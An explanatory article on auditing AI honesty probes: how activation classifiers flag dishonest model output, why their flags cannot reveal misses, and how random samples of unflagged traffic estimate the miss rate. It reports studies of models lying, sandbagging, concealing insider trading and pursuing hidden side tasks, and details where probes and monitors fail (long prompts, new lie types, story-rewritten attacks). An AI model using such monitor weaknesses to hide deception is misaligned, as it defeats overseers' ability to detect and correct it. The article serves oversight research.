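# Estimating how much dishonest output an AI honesty probe misses, by auditing the traffic it did not flag

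## What an honesty probe does in live use, and why its flags do not reveal its misses

An honesty probe is a small classifier that reads a large language model's internal activations while the model is in use and flags output that looks dishonest. Its operator receives the flagged transcripts, which record conversations or tasks that the model carried out with software tools. Staff can read these to determine which flags were correct, but the flagged transcripts don't show how many dishonest ones the probe missed. Lawyers who search a company's files for evidence and medical researchers who screen thousands of studies have a similar problem, because their search results don't show which relevant items were left out. They can estimate how many they missed by reading a random sample of the rejected items. The same method can estimate how much an honesty probe misses, but it is harder to apply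 because dishonest output may be very rare and because deciding whether a model was dishonest often takes more than reading what it wrote.

### From activations to a flag

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each token, each layer of the network computes a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. A probe takes these activations as its input. The probes in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) take them from one layer near the middle of a model in Google's Gemini family.

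The simplest design is the linear probe, which has one weight for each number in the list. It averages the activations over all the tokens, multiplies each average by its weight, adds up the products and adds a constant. A squashing function then turns the total into a score between 0 and 1:

score = σ(w · x̄ + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x̄ is the list of averaged activations, w the list of weights and b the constant. Training finds the w and b that bring the score close to 1 on examples labelled positive and close to 0 on examples labelled negative. The developer then picks a threshold, and the probe flags any transcript that scores above it. For example, a toy model might have only three activations per token, averaging 0.2, 1.0 and −0.5, and a probe with weights 1, 2 and −1 and constant −1.7. The weighted sum plus the constant is 1.0, which gives a score of 0.73. With a threshold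 of 0.9, the probe does not flag this transcript, even though its score is well above 0.5.

An honesty probe differs from other probes in its training labels. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained theirs on 163,016 transcripts labelled by whether they contain a knowing falsehood, which is a statement the model makes despite believing it to be false. A model counts as believing something if, for example, that information appears clearly in the result of a tool it used earlier in the conversation. Misleading but true statements do not count as knowing falsehoods.

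In one test run, an agent built on the open-weight model Qwen3.5-397B did an ordinary job while pursuing a hidden side task. After each step, the researchers inserted a follow-up question about the agent's conduct and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". The resulting score crossed the threshold at the agent's first step towards the side task.

A probe's threshold determines how much dishonest output it misses. Lowering the threshold catches more dishonest transcripts but also flags more honest ones, and in live traffic the false alarms soon outnumber the correct flags. A 1% false-alarm rate on ten million honest transcripts produces 100,000 wrong flags. Developers therefore have good reason to set thresholds high. When Kramár and colleagues chose theirs, they weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. But raising the threshold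 can greatly increase the number of misses. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour in tool-using agents, one probe detected 56.8% of the positive cases at a threshold that allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% at a threshold that allowed 1%.

### Adding a language model as a second reader

A probe adds little to the cost of running a model because the model computes the activations anyway. A second language model that reads every conversation usually judges unfamiliar material better, but it can double the cost of running the service. Kramár and colleagues combine the two in a cascade with two thresholds. The cascade passes text that scores at or below the lower threshold, flags text that scores at or above the upper one, and sends only the text in between to the language model for a decision. Their cascade of a probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash made fewer weighted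 errors on the test sets than Flash alone, at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars are wide. In one configuration, the language model read 8% of the queries.

That last figure matters to an auditor because the great majority of traffic in such a cascade passes on the probe score alone. The cascade can miss a dishonest transcript if the probe scores it below the lower threshold, so the language model never reads it, or if the probe scores it in the middle band and the language model wrongly judges it honest. To count misses, it is simplest to treat the probe and the language model as a single probe, and to call a transcript flagged when their final decision is positive.

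### Who needs the miss rate, and what developers have published

The miss rate is the share of all dishonest transcripts that the probe did not flag. A developer's safety staff need it to judge whether the threshold is too high. An outside auditor of a closed model, one whose weights the developer keeps private, needs it for the same reason but cannot compute activations, try a different probe or re-score old traffic. The auditor has to rely on the developer's reports, which often consist of counts of flags.

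OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its model GPT-6 Astra describes a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This could mean that Astra misbehaved less or that the monitoring missed more. OpenAI also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information into its chain of thought, the written reasoning that the monitoring relies on, which could have increased misses. OpenAI's separate alignment tests do suggest that Astra behaves better, but the flag count alone cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Outside readers also cannot adjust the count for misses, because they have no miss rate for either model.

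As of early October 2026, no developer appears to have announced an honesty probe running on live traffic, so there is no published miss rate for one. The probes known to be in production serve other purposes. Those that Google DeepMind deployed on Gemini screen what users type for attempts at cyber misuse, not the model's output for honesty, and Kramár and colleagues leave probes on output to future research. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI added classifiers on activations with GPT-5.6, also to detect cyber abuse. For the model's own conduct, OpenAI describes classifiers that check Astra's reasoning and actions for unauthorised behaviour. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that it tried several methods that look inside the model, but it used them to investigate the model's behaviour in an alignment assessment rather than to monitor traffic.

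The nearest thing to a published miss rate comes from OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, which describes a monitor that reads the text of a model's chain of thought to look for deception. On an internal dataset of deceptive and non-deceptive conversations, the monitor caught an estimated 84% of the deceptive ones, so it missed about 16%. On a large set of conversations representative of real use, it flagged about 4.8% of responses from the older model o3 and 2.1% from gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI gives no miss rate for those conversations.

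According to the trade news site IT Brief Australia, OpenAI has also said that a monitor on its internal coding agents, which covered tens of millions of runs over five months, flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported. This is some evidence about misses, but employees report only what they happen to notice, and behaviour that people notice is probably also easier for a monitor to catch. Nobody in that check read a random sample of what the monitor had not flagged.

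### The four cells

Suppose a model produces 10,000,000 transcripts in a month and its honesty probe flags 100,000 of them. Staff read all the flagged transcripts and find, without error, that 10,000 are dishonest. The other 9,900,000 transcripts form the unflagged pool, which nobody has read. Let M be the number of dishonest transcripts in that pool.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
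| Dishonest | 10,000 | M | 10,000 + M |
| Honest | 90,000 | 9,900,000 − M | 9,990,000 − M |
| Total | 100,000 | 9,900,000 | 10,000,000 |

M is the number of dishonest transcripts the probe did not flag. Precision is the share of flagged transcripts that are dishonest, and it can be calculated from the left-hand column alone. The other rates depend on M. Recall is the share of all dishonest transcripts that the probe flagged, and the miss rate is one minus recall. The elusion rate, a term from legal document review, is the share of unflagged transcripts that are dishonest. Prevalence is the share of all transcripts that are dishonest. The next table shows these rates for three values of M, all consistent with everything the staff have seen.

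| | Formula | M = 0 | M = 10,000 | M = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 10,000 ÷ 100,000 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Recall | 10,000 ÷ (10,000 + M) | 100% | 50% | 9% |
| Miss rate | M ÷ (10,000 + M) | 0% | 50% | 91% |
| Elusion rate | M ÷ 9,900,000 | 0% | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| Prevalence | (10,000 + M) ÷ 10,000,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.1% |

The unflagged pool could hold no dishonest transcripts or 100,000 of them. The flags and their precision would be the same in both cases, but the miss rate would be 0% in the first and 91% in the second. A developer therefore cannot show which case holds by reporting that staff confirmed 10% of the flags. A rise in precision would not settle the question either, because raising the threshold usually increases both precision and the number of misses.

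The table also shows how easily a low elusion rate can mislead. Only 1% of the unflagged traffic in this month was dishonest, yet the probe missed ten lies for every one it caught. The unflagged pool is 99 times the size of the flagged one, so even a tiny share of it can contain more lies than the probe caught.

### Why labels on flagged transcripts cannot bound the misses

No analysis of the flagged transcripts can narrow M down, as Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*. They study any filter that selects some items for review and sets the rest aside, such as a document search in a lawsuit. Their result applies directly to a probe, with "flagged" in place of "selected" and "dishonest" in place of "relevant".

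Suppose an auditor has a procedure for computing an upper bound on M, the missed count. The procedure may use every flag, the full text of every transcript and a correct label for each of the 100,000 flagged transcripts, but no labels for unflagged transcripts. The auditor claims that M has at most a 5% chance of exceeding the bound, no matter which unflagged transcripts are dishonest.

A worst-case month could have the same transcripts, flags and labels on the flagged transcripts as the real month, but with every unflagged transcript dishonest. The procedure receives the same input in both months, so it must return the same bound (or, if it involves random draws, the same bounds with the same probabilities). In the worst-case month M is 9,900,000, so a valid procedure must return at least 9,900,000 with a probability of 95% or more. It must therefore do the same in the real month. The auditor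 ends up with a bound equal to the size of the unflagged pool, which was known before anyone labelled anything.

Probe scores do not fix the procedure, because they are also the same in both months. The second reader's verdicts in a cascade do not fix it either, even if we trust them completely, because the second reader does not label any transcript that scores below the lower threshold.

The worst-case month, in which the model lies in every unflagged conversation, is not believable. People either assume this or know it from reading ordinary unflagged conversations, which amounts to an informal audit of the unflagged pool. They do not learn it from the flagged transcripts. The argument also holds for less extreme cases. A month with M = 0 and a month with M = 100,000 are both believable, and anyone using a procedure that cannot tell them apart has to allow for the larger number.

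The developer can estimate how many dishonest transcripts the probe missed by labeling a random sample of the unflagged ones. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari point out that the missed count is the size of the unflagged pool multiplied by the elusion rate, which is the share of that pool that is dishonest, and that finding the size requires no labels. In the invented month, the pool holds 9,900,000 transcripts, according to the developer's logs, so the sample is needed only to estimate the elusion rate. To turn the missed count into a miss rate, the developer also needs the number of flagged transcripts that are dishonest, which here is 10,000.

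An auditor who cannot get such a sample has to rely on an assumption instead. One option is to extrapolate from the scores. If dishonesty becomes steadily rarer among flagged transcripts as the score falls towards the threshold, it is presumably rarer still below it. That inference is reasonable, but the extrapolation would have to be very precise. In the invented month, an elusion rate of 1 in 10,000 gives a miss rate of about 9%, while 1 in 1,000 gives about 50%. The trend also cannot reveal a type of lie that the probe always scores low.

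The other option is to use the recall measured on a test set. If the invented probe had the 84% recall that OpenAI measured for its text monitor, it would have missed about 1,900 dishonest transcripts in addition to the 10,000 it caught. That estimate holds only if the probe catches the same share of dishonest transcripts in live traffic as the monitor did in the test set.

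## What test sets show about missed lies, and why live traffic needs its own audit

Recall measured on a test set, a collection of prepared transcripts whose labels the researchers already know, could replace an audit if it held in live traffic. With a recall of r and D dishonest transcripts among the flagged ones, the calculation would be:

missed count = D ÷ r − D

In the invented month, D is 10,000. A recall of 99% would mean about 100 missed transcripts, and a recall of 95% about 530.

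Those two recalls come from an early test that several later studies build on. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, trained linear probes on simple material, such as responses given under instructions to be honest or deceptive. They tested the probes on more realistic cases in which Meta's open-weight model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probe caught 95–99% of the deceptive ones. The invented probe has a similar false-alarm rate of about 0.9% (90,000 of almost ten million honest transcripts).

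The researchers still judged this performance "insufficient as a robust defence against deception". The lies in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* were generally obvious from the full transcript, but the researchers were ultimately worried about lies that are harder to spot. Later tests showed that recall can change greatly with the threshold, the type of lie and the length of the conversation.

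### What AUROC measures

Most of the later studies report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, instead of recall or alongside it. The curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate as the threshold varies. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen dishonest transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 1 means that every lie scores higher than every honest transcript. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a value below 0.5 means that lies tend to score lower than honest transcripts.

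For example, suppose four honest transcripts score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and two dishonest ones score 0.5 and 0.8. There are eight ways to pair a dishonest transcript with an honest one, and the dishonest one scores higher in seven of them, so the AUROC is 7 ÷ 8, or 0.875. A threshold of 0.7 catches one of the two dishonest transcripts and flags no honest ones. A threshold of 0.4 catches both but also flags one honest transcript. Lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.4 therefore raises recall from 50% to 100%, while the AUROC stays the same.

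The gap between the two measures is widest at the low false-alarm rates that live use requires. Let f be the false-alarm rate at the chosen threshold. Any lie that the probe misses scores no higher than the threshold, so it scores below every honest transcript that the probe flags. It therefore loses at least a share f of its comparisons with honest transcripts. The probe misses a share 1 − r of the lies, so the lost comparisons make up at least (1 − r) × f of all pairs. This gives:

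AUROC ≤ 1 − (1 − r) × f

The invented probe has a false-alarm rate of 0.9%, so f is 0.009. At that threshold, a probe can miss half of all lies and still have an AUROC of 0.9955, or miss every lie and still have an AUROC of 0.991. The second case could happen if, for example, fiction-writing sessions made up 0.9% of honest traffic and scored above every lie, while all other honest transcripts scored below every lie. The probe would correctly rank almost all pairs of a lie and an honest transcript, but it would flag only the fiction sessions.

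The recalls of 18.9% and 56.8% that the previous section quoted from *AgentDecept* are a real example of this. Both come from a probe for falsification, meaning explicit claims that the record of the agent's actions contradicts, and the probe's AUROC was 0.979. When the researchers allowed false alarms on 5% of neutral turns, it caught all 37 positive cases. With so few cases, the 18.9% represents only seven transcripts and could easily have been higher or lower. The researchers also obtained the activations by replaying Gemini's transcripts through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and a probe on the model that wrote the text might do better. But they counted false alarms per turn, and a transcript contains many turns, so limiting false alarms to 1% of whole transcripts would require a higher threshold.

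If the invented probe had a recall of 18.9%, it would have missed about 43,000 dishonest transcripts. If it had matched Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' best result, it would have missed about 100. Both probes have an AUROC above 0.95.

### Lies that differ from the training examples

A probe can also fail because lies in live traffic look different from the lies it was trained on. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) tested this on four sizes of Google's open-weight model Gemma 3, from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. The training examples were answers to factual questions, and in half of them the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before the conversation starts) told the model to answer falsely. On new questions of the same kind, the probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.998 at every size.

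Kumar then had the models answer in eight different styles, including those of a pirate, a child and a formal academic. The average AUROC fell to 0.76 for the 4-billion-parameter model and to 0.49 for the largest one. Adding examples in four of the styles to the training data largely fixed this, and the average on the other four was about 0.98 at both sizes. The drop on the largest model also depended on which layer the probe read. In the second experiment, which used a different layer, a probe trained without the added examples still averaged 0.92 on the four held-out styles.

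Changing the type of lie reduced performance more. Kumar compared false answers given on instruction, deception during role-play, and answers that contradict what the model appears to believe. Kumar trained a probe on each type and tested it on the other two, at each of the four model sizes, which gave 24 combinations. The AUROCs ranged from 0.147 to 0.874, and 11 of the 24 were below 0.5, or worse than chance. The lowest came from a probe on the largest model, trained on instructed falsehoods and tested on contradicted beliefs. That probe scored the lie above the honest answer in only about 15% of pairs. A developer who knew this could reverse the scores, but would need labelled lies of the new type to find out.

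Kumar also estimated that 29–41% of the supposedly deceptive answers to factual questions were correct, even though the prompt had told the model to lie. At the two sizes Kumar checked, the probe separated these answers from honest ones as well as it separated the real lies. It may therefore have learned to recognise an instruction to deceive. If so, it could miss lies that a model tells in live use without such an instruction, and its recall on the test set would not reveal the problem.

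Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs*, found similar variation with one probe design on ten datasets. They used the standard honest and deceptive instructions from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues on a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B. The AUROC was 0.984 in a game where the prompt explicitly told the model to lie, but 0.374 on questions where the model knew the facts and was pressured to misstate them. Instructions written for particular kinds of deception, such as concealment or lying under pressure, helped on every dataset and raised the 0.374 to 0.697. These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose the best probe for each dataset using its results on that same dataset.

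They also trained probes directly on examples from each dataset, and these probes scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The activations evidently contain enough information to separate lies from honest answers in nearly every case. But a developer lacks labelled examples of the lies that will occur in live traffic, and those are hard to collect without reading that traffic.

Other kinds of lie detector have this problem too. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models to judge whether a transcript contained a lie. They collected about 200,000 labelled examples in 12 settings, trained Gemma 3 models on half the lie types and tested them on the other half. Training raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the lie types it covered, but on the others the AUROC levelled off at 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than prompting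 a model without fine-tuning. Sandbagging, in which a model hides an ability or underperforms on purpose, was nearly impossible to detect after training on other lie types. Combining more datasets did not help, although adding styles had helped in Kumar's work.

These detectors work differently from probes, and the team doubted some of its labels, so the figures do not predict any probe's recall. But they make it less likely that linear probes miss lies only because of their simplicity.

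An operator can catch more lies by lowering the threshold, but this also raises false alarms. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) set thresholds to reach a chosen recall of between 60% and 99%. When they trained the detector on one dataset and used it on another, false alarms could rise to impractical levels. An operator would then probably raise the threshold again and miss more lies. In live traffic, the operator could not set a threshold for a chosen recall at all, because that takes a labelled set of live lies that includes the ones the probe misses.

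### Long inputs

Long prompts alone can make a probe fail, as Kramár and colleagues found with their probes for Gemini. These probes screen for cyber misuse rather than lies, but they read activations in the same way. The researchers trained them on short prompts, then tested them on harmful requests embedded in large amounts of code, in prompts that ran to around a million tokens.

The linear probe missed 14% of the short attacks and 99% of the long ones. It averages over all the tokens, so a 100-token request in a 900,000-token prompt makes up only about 1/9,000 of the average. A probe that learns how much weight to give each token missed 10% of the short attacks and 88% of the long ones.

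This did not show up in the false alarm rate. The linear probe wrongly flagged about 1% of short everyday prompts and only 0.5% of long ones, so an operator who looked only at the flags might have concluded that the probe worked better on long prompts.

Kramár and colleagues largely solved the problem with a probe that computes a weighted average within every window of ten tokens and takes the highest result. It missed 3% of the long attacks, even though it was trained only on short prompts. But its miss rate still varied with the type of attack. It missed 2% of attacks disguised with known jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's safeguards), 26% of attacks that developed over several turns, and 42% of attacks that a language model had rewritten as part of a story.

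### Evidence that broader training helps

The best results so far come from probes that Hollinsworth and colleagues trained on FIBS, their dataset described in the previous section. It combines 28 families of examples, including ordinary chats, deception games and agents that misreport what their tools returned. The probes did better on new tasks as the researchers added training data. In SHADE-Arena, a set of scenarios in which an agent secretly pursues a side task, their strongest probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best text monitor that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning.

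The most demanding test used two versions of a model, only one of which had a hidden goal. Both denied having it in identical words, so a reader could not tell which denial was a lie. The probe caught 94% of the dishonest denials and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest ones. The researchers had set the threshold on data similar to the training data and did not adjust it for this test. An earlier group had found probes ineffective in this kind of setting.

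This is evidence that a probe can recognise lies unlike those in its training data. A developer with such a probe has much better reason to expect high recall than one whose probe was trained on a single type of instructed lie. With 94% recall, the invented probe would have missed only about 640 dishonest transcripts.

However, a 3% false-alarm rate would produce about 300,000 wrong flags in the invented month, more than three times as many as the staff had to read. A threshold strict enough to reduce that to 90,000 would also lower recall, and the published figures do not include recall at that threshold. The SHADE-Arena result also relied on follow-up questions about the agent's conduct. A general question was enough there, but on a second benchmark with longer episodes, the researchers needed to ask specifically about a hidden side task to avoid false alarms. A live system's operator would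 have to choose the question without knowing what the model might be hiding.

Hollinsworth and colleagues describe FIBS as largely artificial. Only 5.5% of its transcripts contain written reasoning, and most of its settings are simpler than those in which developers deploy their most capable models. Their results give reason to expect fewer misses than with older probes, but the number of misses in a given month depends on which lies the model told.

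### How the mix of lies changes the miss rate

In all these studies, the researchers set up the situations in which a model might lie, so they largely determined how common each type of lie was. Live traffic has its own mix, which nobody knows in advance. A probe's overall recall would change with the mix, even if its recall on each type of lie stayed the same.

Suppose the invented probe catches 95% of false claims to have finished a task, but only 30% of false denials of a mistake. If a is the share of all lies that are false completion claims and the rest are false denials, then:

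recall = 0.95 × a + 0.30 × (1 − a)

The next table applies this to three possible mixes. In each case the probe has caught 10,000 dishonest transcripts, as in the invented month.

| Completion claims among all lies | Recall | Miss rate | Missed count | Completion claims among flagged lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 88.5% | 11.5% | about 1,300 | 97% |
| 50% | 62.5% | 37.5% | 6,000 | 76% |
| 10% | 36.5% | 63.5% | about 17,400 | 26% |

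The miss rate rises from 11.5% to 63.5% even though the probe's recall on each type of lie stays the same. A developer whose test set consisted mainly of false completion claims would report a recall close to 90%, which would be correct for that test set.

AUROC also depends on the mix of lie types. If each type is compared with the same honest transcripts, the overall AUROC is the average of the AUROCs for each type, weighted by that type's share of the lies. For example, if 90% of the lies in a test set are of a type with an AUROC of 0.99 and 10% are of a type with an AUROC of 0.60, the overall AUROC is 0.951. That sounds good, even though the probe does little better than chance on one lie in ten.

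Staff could try to work out the mix from the lies they caught. These overrepresent the type that the probe detects well, as the last column of the table shows, but staff can correct for that by dividing the number of caught lies of each type by the probe's recall for that type. Suppose they sort the 10,000 flagged lies into 7,600 false completion claims and 2,400 false denials. The estimated totals are then 7,600 ÷ 0.95 = 8,000 false completion claims and 2,400 ÷ 0.30 = 8,000 false denials, so the probe missed 16,000 − 10,000 = 6,000 lies.

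That calculation depends on accurate recall figures for each type of lie. If the probe actually catches 10% of live denials, perhaps because the conversations are longer than those in the test set, the 2,400 flagged denials represent 24,000 in total. The probe has then missed about 22,000, although the number of flags is the same. If the probe never catches a third type of lie, staff have no flags of that type to divide by recall, and only a random sample of the unflagged pool could reveal it.

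### Using test results to plan the audit

Test results can still help an auditor plan the audit. The number of transcripts to read depends on how rare lies are in the unflagged pool, and test recall gives a rough estimate of that. In the invented month, a recall of 99% would mean about one lie in every 100,000 unflagged transcripts, and a recall of 18.9% would mean about one in every 230. A developer can narrow this range by testing its own probe at its production threshold, separately for each type of lie. Recalls from published studies are a poor substitute, since most of those studies used other models and thresholds.

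Test results can also help an auditor divide the unflagged pool into strata, which are parts that the auditor samples separately. Kramár and colleagues' results are a good reason to put very long transcripts in their own stratum. Kumar's results suggest doing the same for conversations in which the user asked for a persona or an unusual style. In *AgentDecept*, many of the misleading reports followed a corrupted file, a faulty tool response, or an instruction from someone who appeared to have authority. Those counts are weak evidence about rates, because the researchers did not adjust them for the number of tasks of each kind. But tool errors show up in the logs, so an auditor can put the transcripts that contain them in a separate stratum without reading them.

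A wrong guess does much less harm here than in the formula at the start of this section. If the auditor expects long transcripts to contain most of the missed lies and they contain hardly any, the estimate will be less precise than it could have been. But the mistake does not bias the estimate, as long as the auditor samples at random within every stratum and weights each stratum by its size.

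## Fixing the quantity, the unit and the pool before drawing the sample

Before drawing any transcripts, the auditor and the developer need to agree in writing on what they will estimate, what counts as one item, which traffic they will include and how they will select the sample. Random sampling protects an audit against wrong guesses about where the lies are, but it does not help if the auditor estimates an uninformative quantity or the developer decides what to count after seeing the labels.

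### Four ways to state the same misses

Suppose the elusion rate in the invented month is 0.1%, ignoring sampling error for now. An auditor could report this result in four ways.

| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Elusion rate | 9,900 ÷ 9,900,000 | 0.1% |
| Missed count | 0.1% × 9,900,000 | 9,900 |
| Missed share of all traffic | 9,900 ÷ 10,000,000 | 0.099% |
| Miss rate | 9,900 ÷ (10,000 + 9,900) | 49.7% |

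A developer needs the missed count to know how many lies reached users, and the miss rate to decide whether to lower the threshold. The two don't always change together. If the model starts lying twice as often and the probe still catches half of the lies, the missed count doubles but the miss rate stays the same.

The missed share of all traffic is easy to misread when lies are rare. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give the example of a collection in which 1% of items are relevant. If missed relevant items are guaranteed to make up at most 0.5% of the collection, recall is guaranteed to be only at least 50%. In the invented month, the same 0.5% limit would allow 50,000 missed transcripts, a miss rate of 83%.

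Anyone can lower the elusion rate by adding honest transcripts to the pool. If the developer also logged 9,900,000 automated test calls, none of them dishonest, the elusion rate would halve, but the probe would still miss 9,900 lies.

A court official raised this problem in *Deal Genius v. O2COOL*, a 2023 patent decision summarised by the law firm Sidley. The plaintiff read a sample of 2,397 of the roughly 660,000 documents that its search and review had rejected. It found two relevant ones, an elusion rate of 0.08%, which implied about 530 missed documents. A further search then found 28 relevant documents, none in the sample. The official concluded that the pool contained too many irrelevant documents and that the rate might be "misleading".

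The 28 documents are weak evidence against the sample, because each had about a 0.36% chance of selection and a properly drawn sample would miss all 28 about 90% of the time. But the elusion rate alone could not show whether the original search was adequate. About 530 misses would be few if the search had found 50,000 relevant documents, but many if it had found 500.

The miss rate avoids this problem, but only if the count of caught lies is reliable. *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, a blog post from ACEDS, a trade body for legal document specialists, describes a 2024 study that estimated recall in two ways. In one comparison, an elusion sample alone gave 94% and a stratified sample gave 65%. In the post's other comparisons, the two estimates differed by 16 to 36 percentage points. To guarantee a minimum recall, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari draw separate random samples from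 the selected and the rejected items. The invented month needs only a sample of the unflagged transcripts, because staff have already read every flagged one.

The auditor should also set the required precision in terms of the quantity that matters, here the number of missed transcripts. Lawyers often plan elusion samples for a margin of error of 2 percentage points, which led to what *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) calls an "odd fixation on the number 2399". In the invented month, 2 percentage points of the unflagged pool is 198,000 transcripts, almost twenty times the number caught. The actual error is smaller when lies are rare, but a target such as ruling out more than 20,000 missed transcripts would be more useful.

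### Messages, steps, transcripts and sessions

Rates also depend on what counts as one item. OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that about 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, but only 0.01% of messages did. Both figures can be correct because one such message is enough to count the user, even if the user's other messages show no signs.

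The miss rate also depends on the unit. Suppose each transcript in the invented month contains 20 messages from the model, and each user session contains five transcripts. The probe flags at most one message per transcript and one transcript per session. The dishonest transcripts it catches contain four false messages each, and the ones it misses contain one each. Of the 9,900 missed transcripts, 5,900 come from sessions in which the probe caught another lie. The other 4,000 each come from a different session with no flags.

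| Unit | Total | Dishonest and flagged | Dishonest and missed | Elusion rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message | 200,000,000 | 10,000 | 39,900 | 0.02% | 80% |
| Transcript | 10,000,000 | 10,000 | 9,900 | 0.10% | 50% |
| Session | 2,000,000 | 10,000 | 4,000 | 0.21% | 29% |

Counting by session gives the lowest miss rate, while counting by message gives the lowest elusion rate. A developer who could choose the unit after seeing the results could pick whichever figure looked better. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a paper from OpenAI, avoids this ambiguity by stating its rates per 100,000 turns.

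When a probe monitors an agent, the timing of its flags also matters. Hollinsworth and colleagues divide an agent's run into steps, each consisting of some reasoning, a tool call and the result. They count the first step that pursues the hidden side task, and every step after it, as positive. If an agent begins its side task at step 5 of a 50-step run, 46 steps are positive. A probe that flags only steps 49 and 50 misses 44 of them, even though it has flagged the transcript. An operator who wants to stop the agent before it does damage should set a deadline for the flag and count later flags as misses.

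Their definition of a knowing falsehood also applies only to the final response in a transcript. An auditor who uses it on a conversation with ten responses would have to turn the conversation into ten overlapping transcripts, each ending with a different response, or lies in the first nine would not count.

For most honesty audits, the whole conversation or agent run is the most practical unit. A labeller often has to read all of it to judge one statement, so sampling single messages saves little work. Sampling whole conversations and then counting messages complicates the statistics, because messages from the same conversation tend to resemble each other, so they provide less information than the same number of messages from separate conversations. The auditor also needs a rule for conversations that continue past the end of the month, such as assigning each one to the month of its last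 message.

### When a second model overrules the probe

Suppose the invented probe is part of a cascade. It first selects 300,000 transcripts, and a second model clears 200,000 of them, including 3,000 that are dishonest. Staff receive the other 100,000 as flags. The whole system misses 9,900 dishonest transcripts, made up of those 3,000 and another 6,900 that the probe never selected. The probe's own miss rate is 6,900 ÷ 19,900, or 35%, while the system's is 9,900 ÷ 19,900, or 50%.

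An auditor who sampled only the transcripts the probe scored low would count those 3,000 as neither caught nor missed, and would calculate a miss rate of 6,900 ÷ 16,900, or 41%. The unflagged pool must therefore include everything the second model cleared. The results of Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari hold for a filter that combines any number of detectors.

Staff can also wrongly dismiss a flag. In *Deal Genius*, the pool for elusion testing included documents that the search had found and reviewers had then judged irrelevant. The invented staff make no mistakes, but a real audit should also sample the dismissed flags and report any lies among them separately, because the probe did catch those.

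### Defining the pool

An audit's result applies only to the traffic the auditor sampled from, so the plan should list the dates, products, languages and model versions included. An audit of English-language chats does not provide a miss rate for coding agents that work in Japanese. If the developer changes the model or the threshold partway through a month, that month's traffic forms two pools, and the auditor should estimate a miss rate for each because the rates may differ.

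Privacy settings can also narrow the pool. OpenAI's *Deployment simulation* describes a study of about 1.3 million conversations, all from ChatGPT users who allow OpenAI to improve its models with their data. The findings may not hold for other ChatGPT users or for businesses that use the models through the API.

For some API traffic, the developer has no text to sample. OpenAI's *Your data* describes several arrangements for the logs that the company uses to detect misuse by customers. Those arrangements would also limit an honesty audit that relied on the logs.

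| Arrangement | What OpenAI keeps in these logs | What an auditor could read |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Prompts and responses may be included, usually for up to 30 days | Flagged and unflagged transcripts, before deletion |
| Zero Data Retention | No prompts or responses, apart from rare exceptions for images and files | Almost nothing |
| Private Retention | Encrypted content that staff may not review unless the law requires it | Almost nothing |
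| Safety Retention | Content that classifiers flag as a possible violation | Flagged transcripts only |

Safety Retention would let staff calculate the probe's precision, but it does not preserve the unflagged transcripts. Under Zero Data Retention, staff could not calculate even the precision. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), automated systems can report the type of misuse they detect, but staff cannot read the content even when it is flagged. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic, by contrast, requires 30 days of retention from business customers who want to use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models.

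A 30-day retention period is short for a monthly audit, because in a 31-day month the developer may delete the first day's transcripts before the month ends. The auditor can solve this by drawing part of the sample every day and having the developer keep only the selected transcripts for longer.

### How much unreadable traffic matters

Suppose nobody can read 200,000 of the invented month's transcripts (2% of its traffic), and the probe flagged none of them. They remain in the unflagged pool, but the auditor can sample only the other 9,700,000. If the elusion rate among the readable transcripts is 0.1%, they contain 9,700 missed lies. The total number of missed lies also depends on how many are in the unreadable transcripts.

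| Dishonest share of unreadable transcripts | Missed count | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9,700 | 49.2% |
| 0.1% | 9,900 | 49.7% |
| 1% | 11,700 | 53.9% |
| 10% | 29,700 | 74.8% |
| 100% | 209,700 | 95.4% |

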